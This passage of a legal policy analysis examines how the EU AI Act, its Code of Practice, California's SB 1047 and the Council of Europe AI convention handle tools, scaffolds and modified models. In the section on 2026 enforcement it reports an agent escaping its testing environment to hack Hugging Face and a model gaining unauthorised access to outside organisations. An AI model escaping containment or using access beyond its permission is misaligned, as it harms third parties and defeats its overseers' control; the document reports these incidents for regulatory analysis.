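Tools do not affect this total. If a scaffold improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP might perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP, but the Act would not presume that the first model carried systemic risk.

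A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from the number. The Commission strongly advises the provider to include anything relevant to capability, and lists "expected tool use" as an example. The provider cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a model with good filters still poses the risks that the filters are there to reduce. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the underlying facts change substantially. A provider that had said its model had no tools would presumably have to notify the Commission before adding any.

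### Designation because of tools

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must first conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Point (e) of that annex covers the model's autonomy and its use of tools. The Commission states in its published answers to questions about the Act that either factor "can be decisive".

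This partly corrects the compute threshold. The Commission could designate the model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP because of what it does with tools. The stricter duties would begin as soon as the provider learned of the decision. The provider could ask for a reassessment only after six months, and would need new reasons.

But designation applies to a model and imposes duties on its provider. That makes sense when the provider supplied the tools. If someone else added them to downloaded weights, designation would burden a provider that did not add the tools and cannot remove them, while imposing no duties on the person who did. The Commission has not explained whether point (e) counts tools added by other people, and it describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

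### What the duties are and how long they last

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give other firms the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A free and open-source licence can remove the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

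Applying these duties requires a rule for deciding when one model ends and another begins. Developers continually fine-tune, compress and merge models, so the European Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and continues through development, sale and use. It includes anything the provider does to the model or has someone else do to it.

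Unlike the trained-parameters test, the guidelines let a provider attach adapters or retrain the weights many times and still have one model. An inspector therefore could not use checksums to determine whether two weights files are legally the same model. When someone other than the provider modifies the model, the guidelines use a different rule, based on how much training compute the change took, and connecting a tool takes none.

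The duties also depend on the model being placed on the market, which means it is first supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A provider can do this by offering the model as a download or over the internet, or by putting it in a chatbot or mobile app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

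A model built into a system still counts as placed on the market, so a company can't avoid the Act's rules for models by supplying one only inside a product. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Korean firm, which builds an app around it and sells it in France. The model reaches the EU market with the app, and the American developer is the model's provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out distribution in the EU, the Korean firm would be the provider instead. In both cases the provider's duties concern the model, and the rest of the app comes under the Act's rules for systems.

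### How the Code of Practice deals with tools

The Act states its duties briefly, and most of the detail is in a code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). By April 2026, its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Moonshot, which have both published open-weight models, were not listed as signatories. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

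In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, Recital (b) states that the chapter concerns providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But it extends risk assessment to the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available during use, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. The drafters included these because they influence the model's effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective.

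The glossary classifies copies of a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model, just like copies with different fine-tuning or safeguards. A model with a browser is therefore another version of the model, and the provider's duties can apply to that version.

Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk outside the weights. They include access to tools, other AI systems, more computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure, as well as the level of human oversight. The list comes close to covering the authority that an organisation gives an agent.

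#### What providers must test

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's capabilities, its tendencies and its affordances, roughly what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do. Appendix 3.2 requires providers to draw out those abilities with state-of-the-art techniques, such as adjusting the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and the computation per task. The tests must at least match:

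- the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the situation under study;
- the expected conditions of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

Expected use includes any integration that the provider plans or is considering. It also includes integrations that already exist for similar models, if the provider knows about them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model. A provider therefore cannot limit its tests to the products it intends to sell.

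Under Appendix 3.2, a provider would struggle to defend reporting only GPT-5.4's lowest CORE-Bench score, because the model scored far higher with Codex CLI, a widely available product.

It is harder to judge whether providers have matched the skill of misusers, because the appendix doesn't specify a budget for them. The glossary does describe attackers who might try to steal a model, as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. People with those resources could afford the $22,000 automated search in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. If the Code assumes that misusers have similar resources, providers should run similar searches before release.

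#### When new tools require another assessment

Under Measure 1.2, providers run lighter evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle at points they choose in advance, which can include a change in affordances or in computation per task. Providers must carry out a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, and again when Measure 7.6 requires them to update the model report, the document in which they explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable.

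That update is due when a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The examples in Measure 7.6 include:

- a material change in what the model can do, such as through "access to additional tools" or more computation during use;
- a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems;
- a serious incident or near miss;
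- developments that make the earlier evaluations unreliable.

Connecting the model to a laboratory robot would probably be enough, even though the model's weights stay the same, but replacing one search engine with another probably would not.

If a provider deliberately changes its own model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Given the glossary, this probably includes releasing a version with new tools. If the assessment is required on other grounds, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

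Measure 3.5 covers how a provider learns about changes. A provider that sells or runs systems containing its own model must monitor the model inside those systems. For systems built by others, the suggested methods include user feedback, incident reports, and watching software repositories and public forums. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

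The model report must describe the tests, how the provider drew out the model's abilities, and its assumptions about how the model would be integrated into systems. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could use this information to see whether the provider had used a serious scaffold, but would not get a list of the systems other people had built.

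### Whether foreseeable integration is enough

There is a good argument that rules like these make it unnecessary to cover deployed systems for this kind of risk. Most added capability comes from familiar sources that a provider can test before release, such as search, code execution and a loop that keeps the model working. Dan and colleagues found that the best general coding scaffolds now give similar scores. Testing with a few of them should therefore reveal most of what the others could do. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin for tests that understate a model's abilities and for improvements made after the assessment, similar to the buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended. Regulators would also deal with a small number of providers instead of many thousands of systems.

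The argument is strongest when the provider runs the model on its own servers. If a customer connects a hosted model to new equipment, the requests still pass through the provider's computers. The provider may notice the change in its records, although a request containing radar readings may look like any other block of numbers. If it does notice, it can restrict the customer's access or stop supplying the model.

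A provider that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to see and control how the model is used. Anyone can run a copy on private machines and add tools that appear in no repository or forum. Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice applies only after the provider becomes aware of a reason to update its report, so a private system may never trigger it. If the provider finds out, Measure 4.2 lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as possible responses, but none of these affects the copies people already have.

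However, the duties before release are stricter for open weights. A provider that publishes its weights can rarely exclude any use already known for similar models, so Appendix 3.2 requires it to test a wide range of tools. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the way the provider releases the model and can withstand attempts to remove them. If the risks are still unacceptable, the provider must not release the model. In practice, the decision whether to release is the Code's main protection against what strangers might build with the model, and it depends on what the provider can predict at the time.

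Some later improvements are hard to predict. A provider publishing weights in early 2025 could not have tested its model with the automated scaffold design in *Meta-Harness*, which became practical about a year later. The provider could have left a margin for unknown improvements, but it would have had to guess the size. It would also have to reassess the model once such methods made the earlier tests unreliable, though this would not affect copies already downloaded. Monitoring ends when the provider retires the model from the market, but people can keep using the weights.

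Other capabilities depend on the particular place where a model is used. A provider can foresee that somebody might connect its model to machinery, and it might test this in a simulator, but it cannot test the model with a private organisation's records, sensors and staff.

### The hypothetical model under these rules

The rules cover the hypothetical model from earlier, which was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. It generates text, and its training compute is 300 times the threshold for generality and three times the threshold for systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, preferably before training starts. Publishing the weights as part of a commercial activity places the model on the market. An open-source licence would not remove any duties, because the model carries systemic risk.

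Nobody retrains the model afterwards, so the developer remains its provider in all five settings. The table shows what the developer could test before release, assuming it follows the Code, and what would remain unknown.

| Setting | What the developer could test | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chat interface | Conversation, including attempts at misuse | Which filters the firm will add or leave out |
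| 2. Search over internal documents | Search over sample documents | What the organisation's documents contain |
| 3. Code execution and external software | Scaffolds and tools already used with similar models | Private scaffolds, login credentials and permissions |
| 4. Live sensors and authority to give orders | Control of simulated equipment | The actual sensors, machines and chain of command |
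| 5. Use by a defence ministry | The same as in setting 4 | The ministry's purposes and operations |

The first three settings are foreseeable, and a developer that tested none of them would have done a poor assessment. The fourth is foreseeable only as a general possibility. If a newspaper reported that an organisation was using the model to direct people and machines, the developer would have grounds to update its report and repeat the full assessment. It might also take down the weights, but the organisation could keep using its own copy.

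It would have no duties as a provider of the model, because connecting sensors involves no training. Its duties, if any, would come from the Act's rules for systems, and the ministry's would also depend on the Act's military exclusion. The rules for models therefore apply to the fourth setting only through the developer, who knows the least about that setting.

### What changed in 2026

The rules appear to be the same as in 2025. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) described one of the Code's commitments as it stood in the original. This is slightly less certain for the guidelines, which the Commission's page dates to 18 July 2025 but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates to 18 July 2026. The identical day and month suggest a typing error rather than a new version.

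The AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. It can now fine providers, demand information from them, order them to reduce risks, and obtain access to models for testing. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

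Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers risk assessment and security.

An investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic soon raised a harder question about what the rules cover. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found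 these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Some lawyers think this means the Act does not cover testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission disagrees and says the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market.

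Both positions have some support in the text. The guidelines require notification before training is complete, which would make little sense if duties began only at release. But the exclusion must apply to some models, most obviously those that are never released. A possible compromise is that once a provider places a model on the market, its duties also cover the model's earlier development. An experimental model that was never released would then stay outside the rules, even if an agent built on it had broken into another company's computers.

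That would be a serious gap for capabilities that come from tools. A developer can give an unreleased model internet access and code execution, and the resulting agent can cause harm before any product exists. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which safety measures they could require, potentially including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the problem. Such an order would go to the model's provider, but it would restrict the system and leave the weights unchanged.

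## When a modified model counts as a new one

Under the EU AI Act, everything a provider does to its own general-purpose model is part of one lifecycle, so the provider's duties carry over to each new version. When another company changes the model, the original provider may never learn of it. The European Commission's guidelines call that company a downstream modifier and set a rule for when it becomes a provider itself.

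### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission interprets it to mean that a company becomes one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission adds an indicator that companies can calculate, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

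The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a company retrains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same as in the original training, so reaching the threshold takes about a third as much data as the original training did.

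For the hypothetical model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the figures are:

- Threshold: 3×10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP
- An adapter trained with 3×10^22 FLOP: 3×10^22 ÷ 3×10^25 = 0.1% of the original compute
- A scaffold: no training compute at all

The ten thousand chips that trained the model in five weeks could train the adapter in 50 minutes, but would take nearly twelve days to reach the threshold.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of the training compute that defines the model's class. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models. This fallback can be stricter than the main rule. A company that used 5×10^24 FLOP to modify the hypothetical model would become a provider only if it could not work out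 the original figure.

A company that fine-tunes a model may not count as its modifier. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, the change may count as the developer's.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, a new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks. This is because, in the Commission's view, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect those risks.

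### What the rule misses

The rule wrongly counts few modified models as new, because it counts few at all. The European Commission's published answers to questions say that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications are currently large enough. That could change as developers use more compute in the later stages of training. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) cites an estimate that these stages may have taken 40% of the total compute behind OpenAI's o1. That is two thirds of what the earlier stages took, so an outside company that did the same work would be well over the threshold.

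The bigger problem is that changes that take little compute can be dangerous. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model misbehave in unexpected ways. They also imagine a company that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the company does not count as a provider, nobody has to assess the risks of the result, since the original developer didn't make the change and a chatbot is not a high-risk system. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal critique, likewise lists fine-tuning by later companies among the loopholes in the Act's model rules.

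Companies could also divide the work. If three companies each added 30% to the compute of the version they received, the total would more than double (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), but none would reach the one-third threshold. A consultation draft would have partly addressed this by making a modifier a provider if its training took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg supported the idea, but the final guidelines do not include it. A company can therefore add 2.5×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8×10^24, which takes the total past 10^25, and still be below the one-third threshold.

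### Whether the capability wording could catch a scaffold

The indicator is only a sign of a significant change, and a scaffold can cause such a change without ever reaching the indicator. A modifier exactly at the threshold has multiplied the total training compute by 1.33, while Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The gap is wide, although the two factors are not strictly comparable because a company can aim its fine-tuning at one skill.

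The guidelines give some support to a broad reading, because they describe fine-tuning as just one way of modifying a model and cover modifiers who also build the model into a system. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring its signatories to treat access to additional tools as a possible material change in what their own model can do.

However, the European Commission's wording concerns the *model's* capabilities, and the guidelines treat a company that builds a model into a system separately, as a possible provider of that system. The modifier's duties also fit only someone who did some training, since someone who had only written a scaffold would have no training data to summarise. The Commission's answers to questions are narrower still, and give the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

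Many evaluators test models with tools, and a regulator could reasonably argue that a model's capabilities include whatever it can do with them. That argument probably would not persuade a court to treat a company as the provider of a model whose weights it never changed.

An automated search for a better scaffold is a slightly harder case because it uses a lot of compute. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Providers can leave out experiments that helped only by teaching people something, but in *Darwin Gödel Machine* the improvements stayed in the software. Even if that search counted, it used far less than a third of a leading model's training compute.

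### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

A scaffold can trigger a test in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters.

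Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that meets both of these conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or changes the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

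This definition does not depend on training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, lists external tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance. It also lists changes to human oversight, which would include letting an agent act without approval. The list is a proposal for official guidance, which the AI Office had not yet issued in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared.

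False alarms are a bigger concern here than under the one-third rule. CERRE describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page supplied by the vendor. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and it is unclear which would count. If they all did, companies might put off improvements to avoid another assessment. EU guidance on product rules reduces this burden somewhat, since a provider need not repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect.

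Whether a modified model counts as a new one depends largely on how broad the provider's first assessment was. A provider that planned for a set of tools and assessed them at the start can add them later without a new assessment. This is sensible if the provider actually tested the tools, but much less so if it described them in terms vague enough to cover almost anything.

The test can also miss changes that involve several systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The monitoring system uses those scores to help set its alarms. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms now rely on scores unlike those used to validate them. The monitoring system may get worse even though nobody has changed it, and neither system has undergone a substantial modification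 when judged on its own.

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone modifying the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that finds new ways to combine its tools and one that builds up memory over many sessions. The provider may have approved every component without assessing the resulting behaviour. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, which might catch some of these changes.

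The test has had little practical effect so far. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The test also requires an earlier assessment to compare the changed system against. A general-purpose assistant outside the high-risk areas has no such assessment, so a company could give it access to a browser and a bank account without the change counting as a substantial modification.

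### California's covered model derivatives

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with "covered model derivatives". A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy with limited fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software.

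A scaffold is other software, so a covered model in a scaffold would have been a derivative rather than a new model, and whoever wrote the scaffold would not have become its developer. A company that modified a covered model would have become the developer only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. For any smaller change, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

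Nearly every product built on a covered model would have been a derivative, since people can hardly use a model without other software. This broad definition would have been less burdensome than it seems, because it did not require the makers of those products to carry out assessments. The bill also excluded harms from software combined with a model if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause them.

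The bill's rules on derivatives had the same weakness as the EU's rules for models, because they made developers responsible for combinations they might never see. They also applied only to derivatives of models above the compute threshold. The hypothetical model, at 3×10^25 FLOP, was below that threshold, so the rules would not have covered it with any scaffold. Newsom objected to this focus on large, expensive models, and said the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

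### Sorting changes by kind and consequence

Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third threshold but add a second way to become a provider. They rank ways of customising a model from slight to extensive: writing prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature, retrieving documents, building custom chatbots, fine-tuning, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They would generally treat a distilled model as entirely new.

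For the other kinds of change, a modifier would become a provider if it passed the compute threshold or if a "consequence scan" revealed major new risks. The scan comes from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they are.

Under this test, changing the temperature would rarely make a model count as new, while further training on human feedback usually would. A new system prompt normally would not, but one that told the model to produce hate speech could. Such configuration can greatly affect a model's output. According to Sun and colleagues, the court in the Shanghai case mentioned earlier found that components added by the app's developers had drawn out obscene material.

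The ranking does not list scaffolds separately, but the test could cover them because a scan does not depend on compute. Scanning a model connected to a laboratory robot, for example, would presumably reveal a major risk. But Hacker and Holweg are cautious about going this far. They write that a substantial modification generally requires changed parameters, and they would treat someone who adds document retrieval to a model as a model provider only if the risks were truly catastrophic.

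In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a system that helps factory workers maintain machinery retrieves an outdated manual, and a worker is injured. A model evaluation would probably compare the system's answers with the documents in its database, find that they matched, and miss the mistake. Hacker and Holweg conclude that liability law and the rules for systems are better suited to such cases. Their argument is persuasive for an outdated manual, but less so for a scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking, because a model evaluation could detect that improvement.

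The drawback of the test is that every company that edits a system prompt would have to do at least a brief scan. A false alarm would also be expensive if, as Hacker and Holweg argue, the new provider should count as a manufacturer under EU product liability law. It would then be exposed to claims for deaths, injuries and damage to consumers' property or data. But the modifier carries out its own scan and has good reason to avoid becoming a provider, so missed risks seem more likely than false alarms.

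### Measuring changed behaviour

A regulator could instead test the model before and after the change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked out how to do this in a study for the European Commission's research centre. They would give each version a level in four broad areas, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and add up the absolute differences:

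d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C is a level before the change and C′ is the level after it. If a model went from levels of 4, 5, 3 and 4 to 4, 5, 4.5 and 3.5, the distance would be 0 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. A company could not avoid the threshold by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, as long as the regulator always compared the result with the original model.

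They also consider comparing answers to individual questions. Two versions can have the same score and still get different questions right, so the measure corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two versions each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 65% of the questions. If the two versions agree on 90%, then κ ≈ 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the capability levels for general-purpose models, because the comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the regulator picks.

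Broad levels can miss narrow changes. If a company trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, all four levels might stay the same even though the model would be much riskier. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies but leave the details to later work. The sum also treats losses like gains, so a compressed copy that had become worse at everything could count as a new model, which would be a false alarm if the purpose were to find new dangers.

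They do not set a threshold, which they regard as a policy choice. A sample compliance report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) shows the same problem with Article 3(23). After fine-tuning, a model recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. The drop is plainly relevant, but the article sets no numerical limit, so someone still has to decide whether the drop requires a new assessment.

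Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that testing every modified model would be moderately burdensome. They propose experiments to find indicators that are easier to measure for common kinds of change. For compression, for example, researchers would store several models at lower and lower numerical precision and measure how much their capability levels changed. If precision predicted the change well, regulators could set a limit on precision and skip most of the tests.

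Under the framework as written, adding tools would not make a model new. Pacchiardi and colleagues count scaffolding, tool use and better prompts among the techniques that do not directly modify a model, and they leave open how far a regulator should consider the rest of the system. But the same method would work for scaffolds. A regulator could run the tests with and without one, and the scores could differ even if the weights stayed the same. GPT-5.4's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled from one scaffold to another, which would count as a large change. The regulator would have to specify a reference scaffold, because otherwise companies could choose one that made the difference look small.

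### Three changes to the hypothetical model

The table applies each rule to an adapter and to two of the earlier settings. The row for SB 1047 assumes the model is large enough to be covered by the bill.

| Rule | Adapter trained with 3×10^22 FLOP | Scaffold with code execution | Live sensors and authority to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | No new provider | No new provider | No new provider |
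| Substantial modification, if the system is high-risk | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Very likely, if unplanned |
| SB 1047 | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| Hacker and Holweg | Only if a scan finds major risks | Only if a scan finds major risks | Probably |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | If behaviour changes enough | No, as written | No, as written |

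Extending the behavioural test to scaffolds would help with code execution but not much with the authority to give orders. That authority does not change how well a system answers test questions, so the system's score could stay the same while its power over people and machines grew. To notice that change, an inspector would have to check the system's permissions and who must approve its actions.

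## The Council of Europe convention's lifecycle of an AI system

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its framework convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention covers activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement. Connecting a tool to the system is one of those activities, so the convention can cover it even if the weights stay the same, regardless of who connects the tool or how little computation that takes.

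### How the convention defines its object

Article 2 adopts the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. The treaty's articles, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce in full, don't define a model or set a compute threshold. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts AI systems with simpler software that only follows rules written by people. A country can make the definition more precise in its own law but can't narrow it.

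The duties apply to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The treaty doesn't define the lifecycle, but the drafters write in the explanatory report that they meant every activity from design to retirement, whoever carries it out. They deliberately left the list of activities open because it depends on the technology and will change, but they give eight examples, drawing on the OECD's work. The table applies these examples to a public benefits office that builds an assistant on an open-weight model.

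| Activity | What it could include |
|---|---|
| 1. Planning and design | The office chooses which decisions the assistant will help with |
| 2. Data collection and processing | Staff gather past claims |
| 3. Development, including building or fine-tuning a model | A contractor trains an adapter on those claims and writes a scaffold |
| 4. Testing, verification and validation | The contractor compares the assistant's answers with officials' decisions |
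| 5. Supply | The contractor hands over the finished system |
| 6. Deployment | The office connects the system to its case files and payment software |
| 7. Operation and monitoring | Officials use the system and check its logs |
| 8. Retirement | The office switches it off and cancels its login credentials |

The drafters mention fine-tuning by name but not tools or integration. Writing a scaffold looks like development, and connecting it to the office's software looks like deployment. If the office adds another tool a year later, that could be part of operation or a new round of development. The stage assigned to each change makes little difference because the duties cover the whole lifecycle. Under the AI Act's one-third rule, by contrast, it matters a great deal whether a change involves training.

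Models come into the convention only through the third activity, as something people build to make a system. An open-weights model that thousands of firms download belongs to thousands of lifecycles, and the drafters don't explain how much of each one concerns the original developer. If the developer publishes only a weights file, there may be no system yet, at least under the definition from Sun and colleagues. The drafters partly deal with this by expecting that once a system that came out of research is available for use, its earlier design and development will comply as well.

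### When the lifecycle starts again

The eight activities often overlap or repeat. According to the explanatory report, they may also start over after "substantial changes in the system or its intended use". This condition resembles the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, but it applies to any system the convention covers, even one that has not had a conformity assessment.

It could also cover a change in authority alone. Suppose the benefits office's assistant recommends decisions and an official approves each one, but the office later lets the assistant decide claims by itself. The software is the same, but its intended use has changed from advising officials to replacing them, so the lifecycle could start again.

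It is less clear what the office would then have to do. The restart appears only in the explanatory report. The closest rule in the treaty is Article 16(2)(g), under which states must require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and when it is significantly modified. The treaty doesn't define significant modification, so a state could reasonably decide that the office had changed how it used the system without modifying it, and require no new test.

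The drafters also state that their report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, although it may help people understand it. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the general rules for interpreting treaties still allow readers to use such a report as context or as a supplementary source. A government that wanted to leave later tool connections out of the lifecycle would have trouble reconciling that with the report, but could point out that the report isn't binding.

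### What states must do about public bodies and companies

The convention imposes duties on the states that ratify it, which it calls parties, and does not directly bind companies. Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. The drafters interpret "public authority" broadly, to include bodies from the supranational to the municipal level. The rule would therefore cover the benefits office and a contractor running the assistant for it.

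For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare how it will do this, either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Such measures don't have to include new legislation, and the drafters accept that they may be administrative or voluntary.

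The Dutch government's Treaty Database page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three different declarations. Norway chose to apply Chapters II to VI, and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU declared that it would apply those chapters to companies through the AI Act and possibly other EU law. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish applying the chapters from taking other measures, since a state has wide discretion under both options.

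The EU has declared that it will implement the convention mainly through its AI Act, so the lifecycle definition adds much less there. If a company gives new tools to an assistant outside the Act's high-risk areas, for example, the convention probably won't add any duties.

Article 1(2) requires measures for both public and private activity to be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how likely the harm is. A state can therefore impose much stricter requirements on a system that decides asylum claims than on one that corrects spelling. It can also rely on existing laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection. The convention leaves each state to judge the severity and likelihood of harm, whereas the AI Act has compute thresholds and lists of high-risk uses.

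### Risk management and human oversight

Article 16 is the part of the convention best suited to systems that change. It requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must, as appropriate:

- take account of the system's context and intended use, and of how severe and likely the effects are;
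- consider the views of people whose rights the system may affect;
- apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle;
- include monitoring and documentation;
- require testing before first use and after significant modification.

The drafters describe the first assessment as only one step in a longer process, and ask for attention to changing conditions where people use the system. Such an assessment would naturally include the system's tools and permissions. Monitoring could also detect changes that happen without anyone modifying the system, such as the growth of an agent's memory.

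States can considerably weaken the assessment requirement. Under the Council of Europe convention, a party may sort systems into risk categories in its regulations, leave the assessment to the people responsible for each system, or do both. It may also limit those people's assessments to predefined categories. If a country's categories covered recruitment and policing but not general office agents, nobody would have to assess an office agent after it gained access to new software.

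Article 16(4) requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium, a ban or another measure. Each party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A ban under this article would apply to a use, such as a particular kind of surveillance. The drafters recommend a ban only for unacceptable risks.

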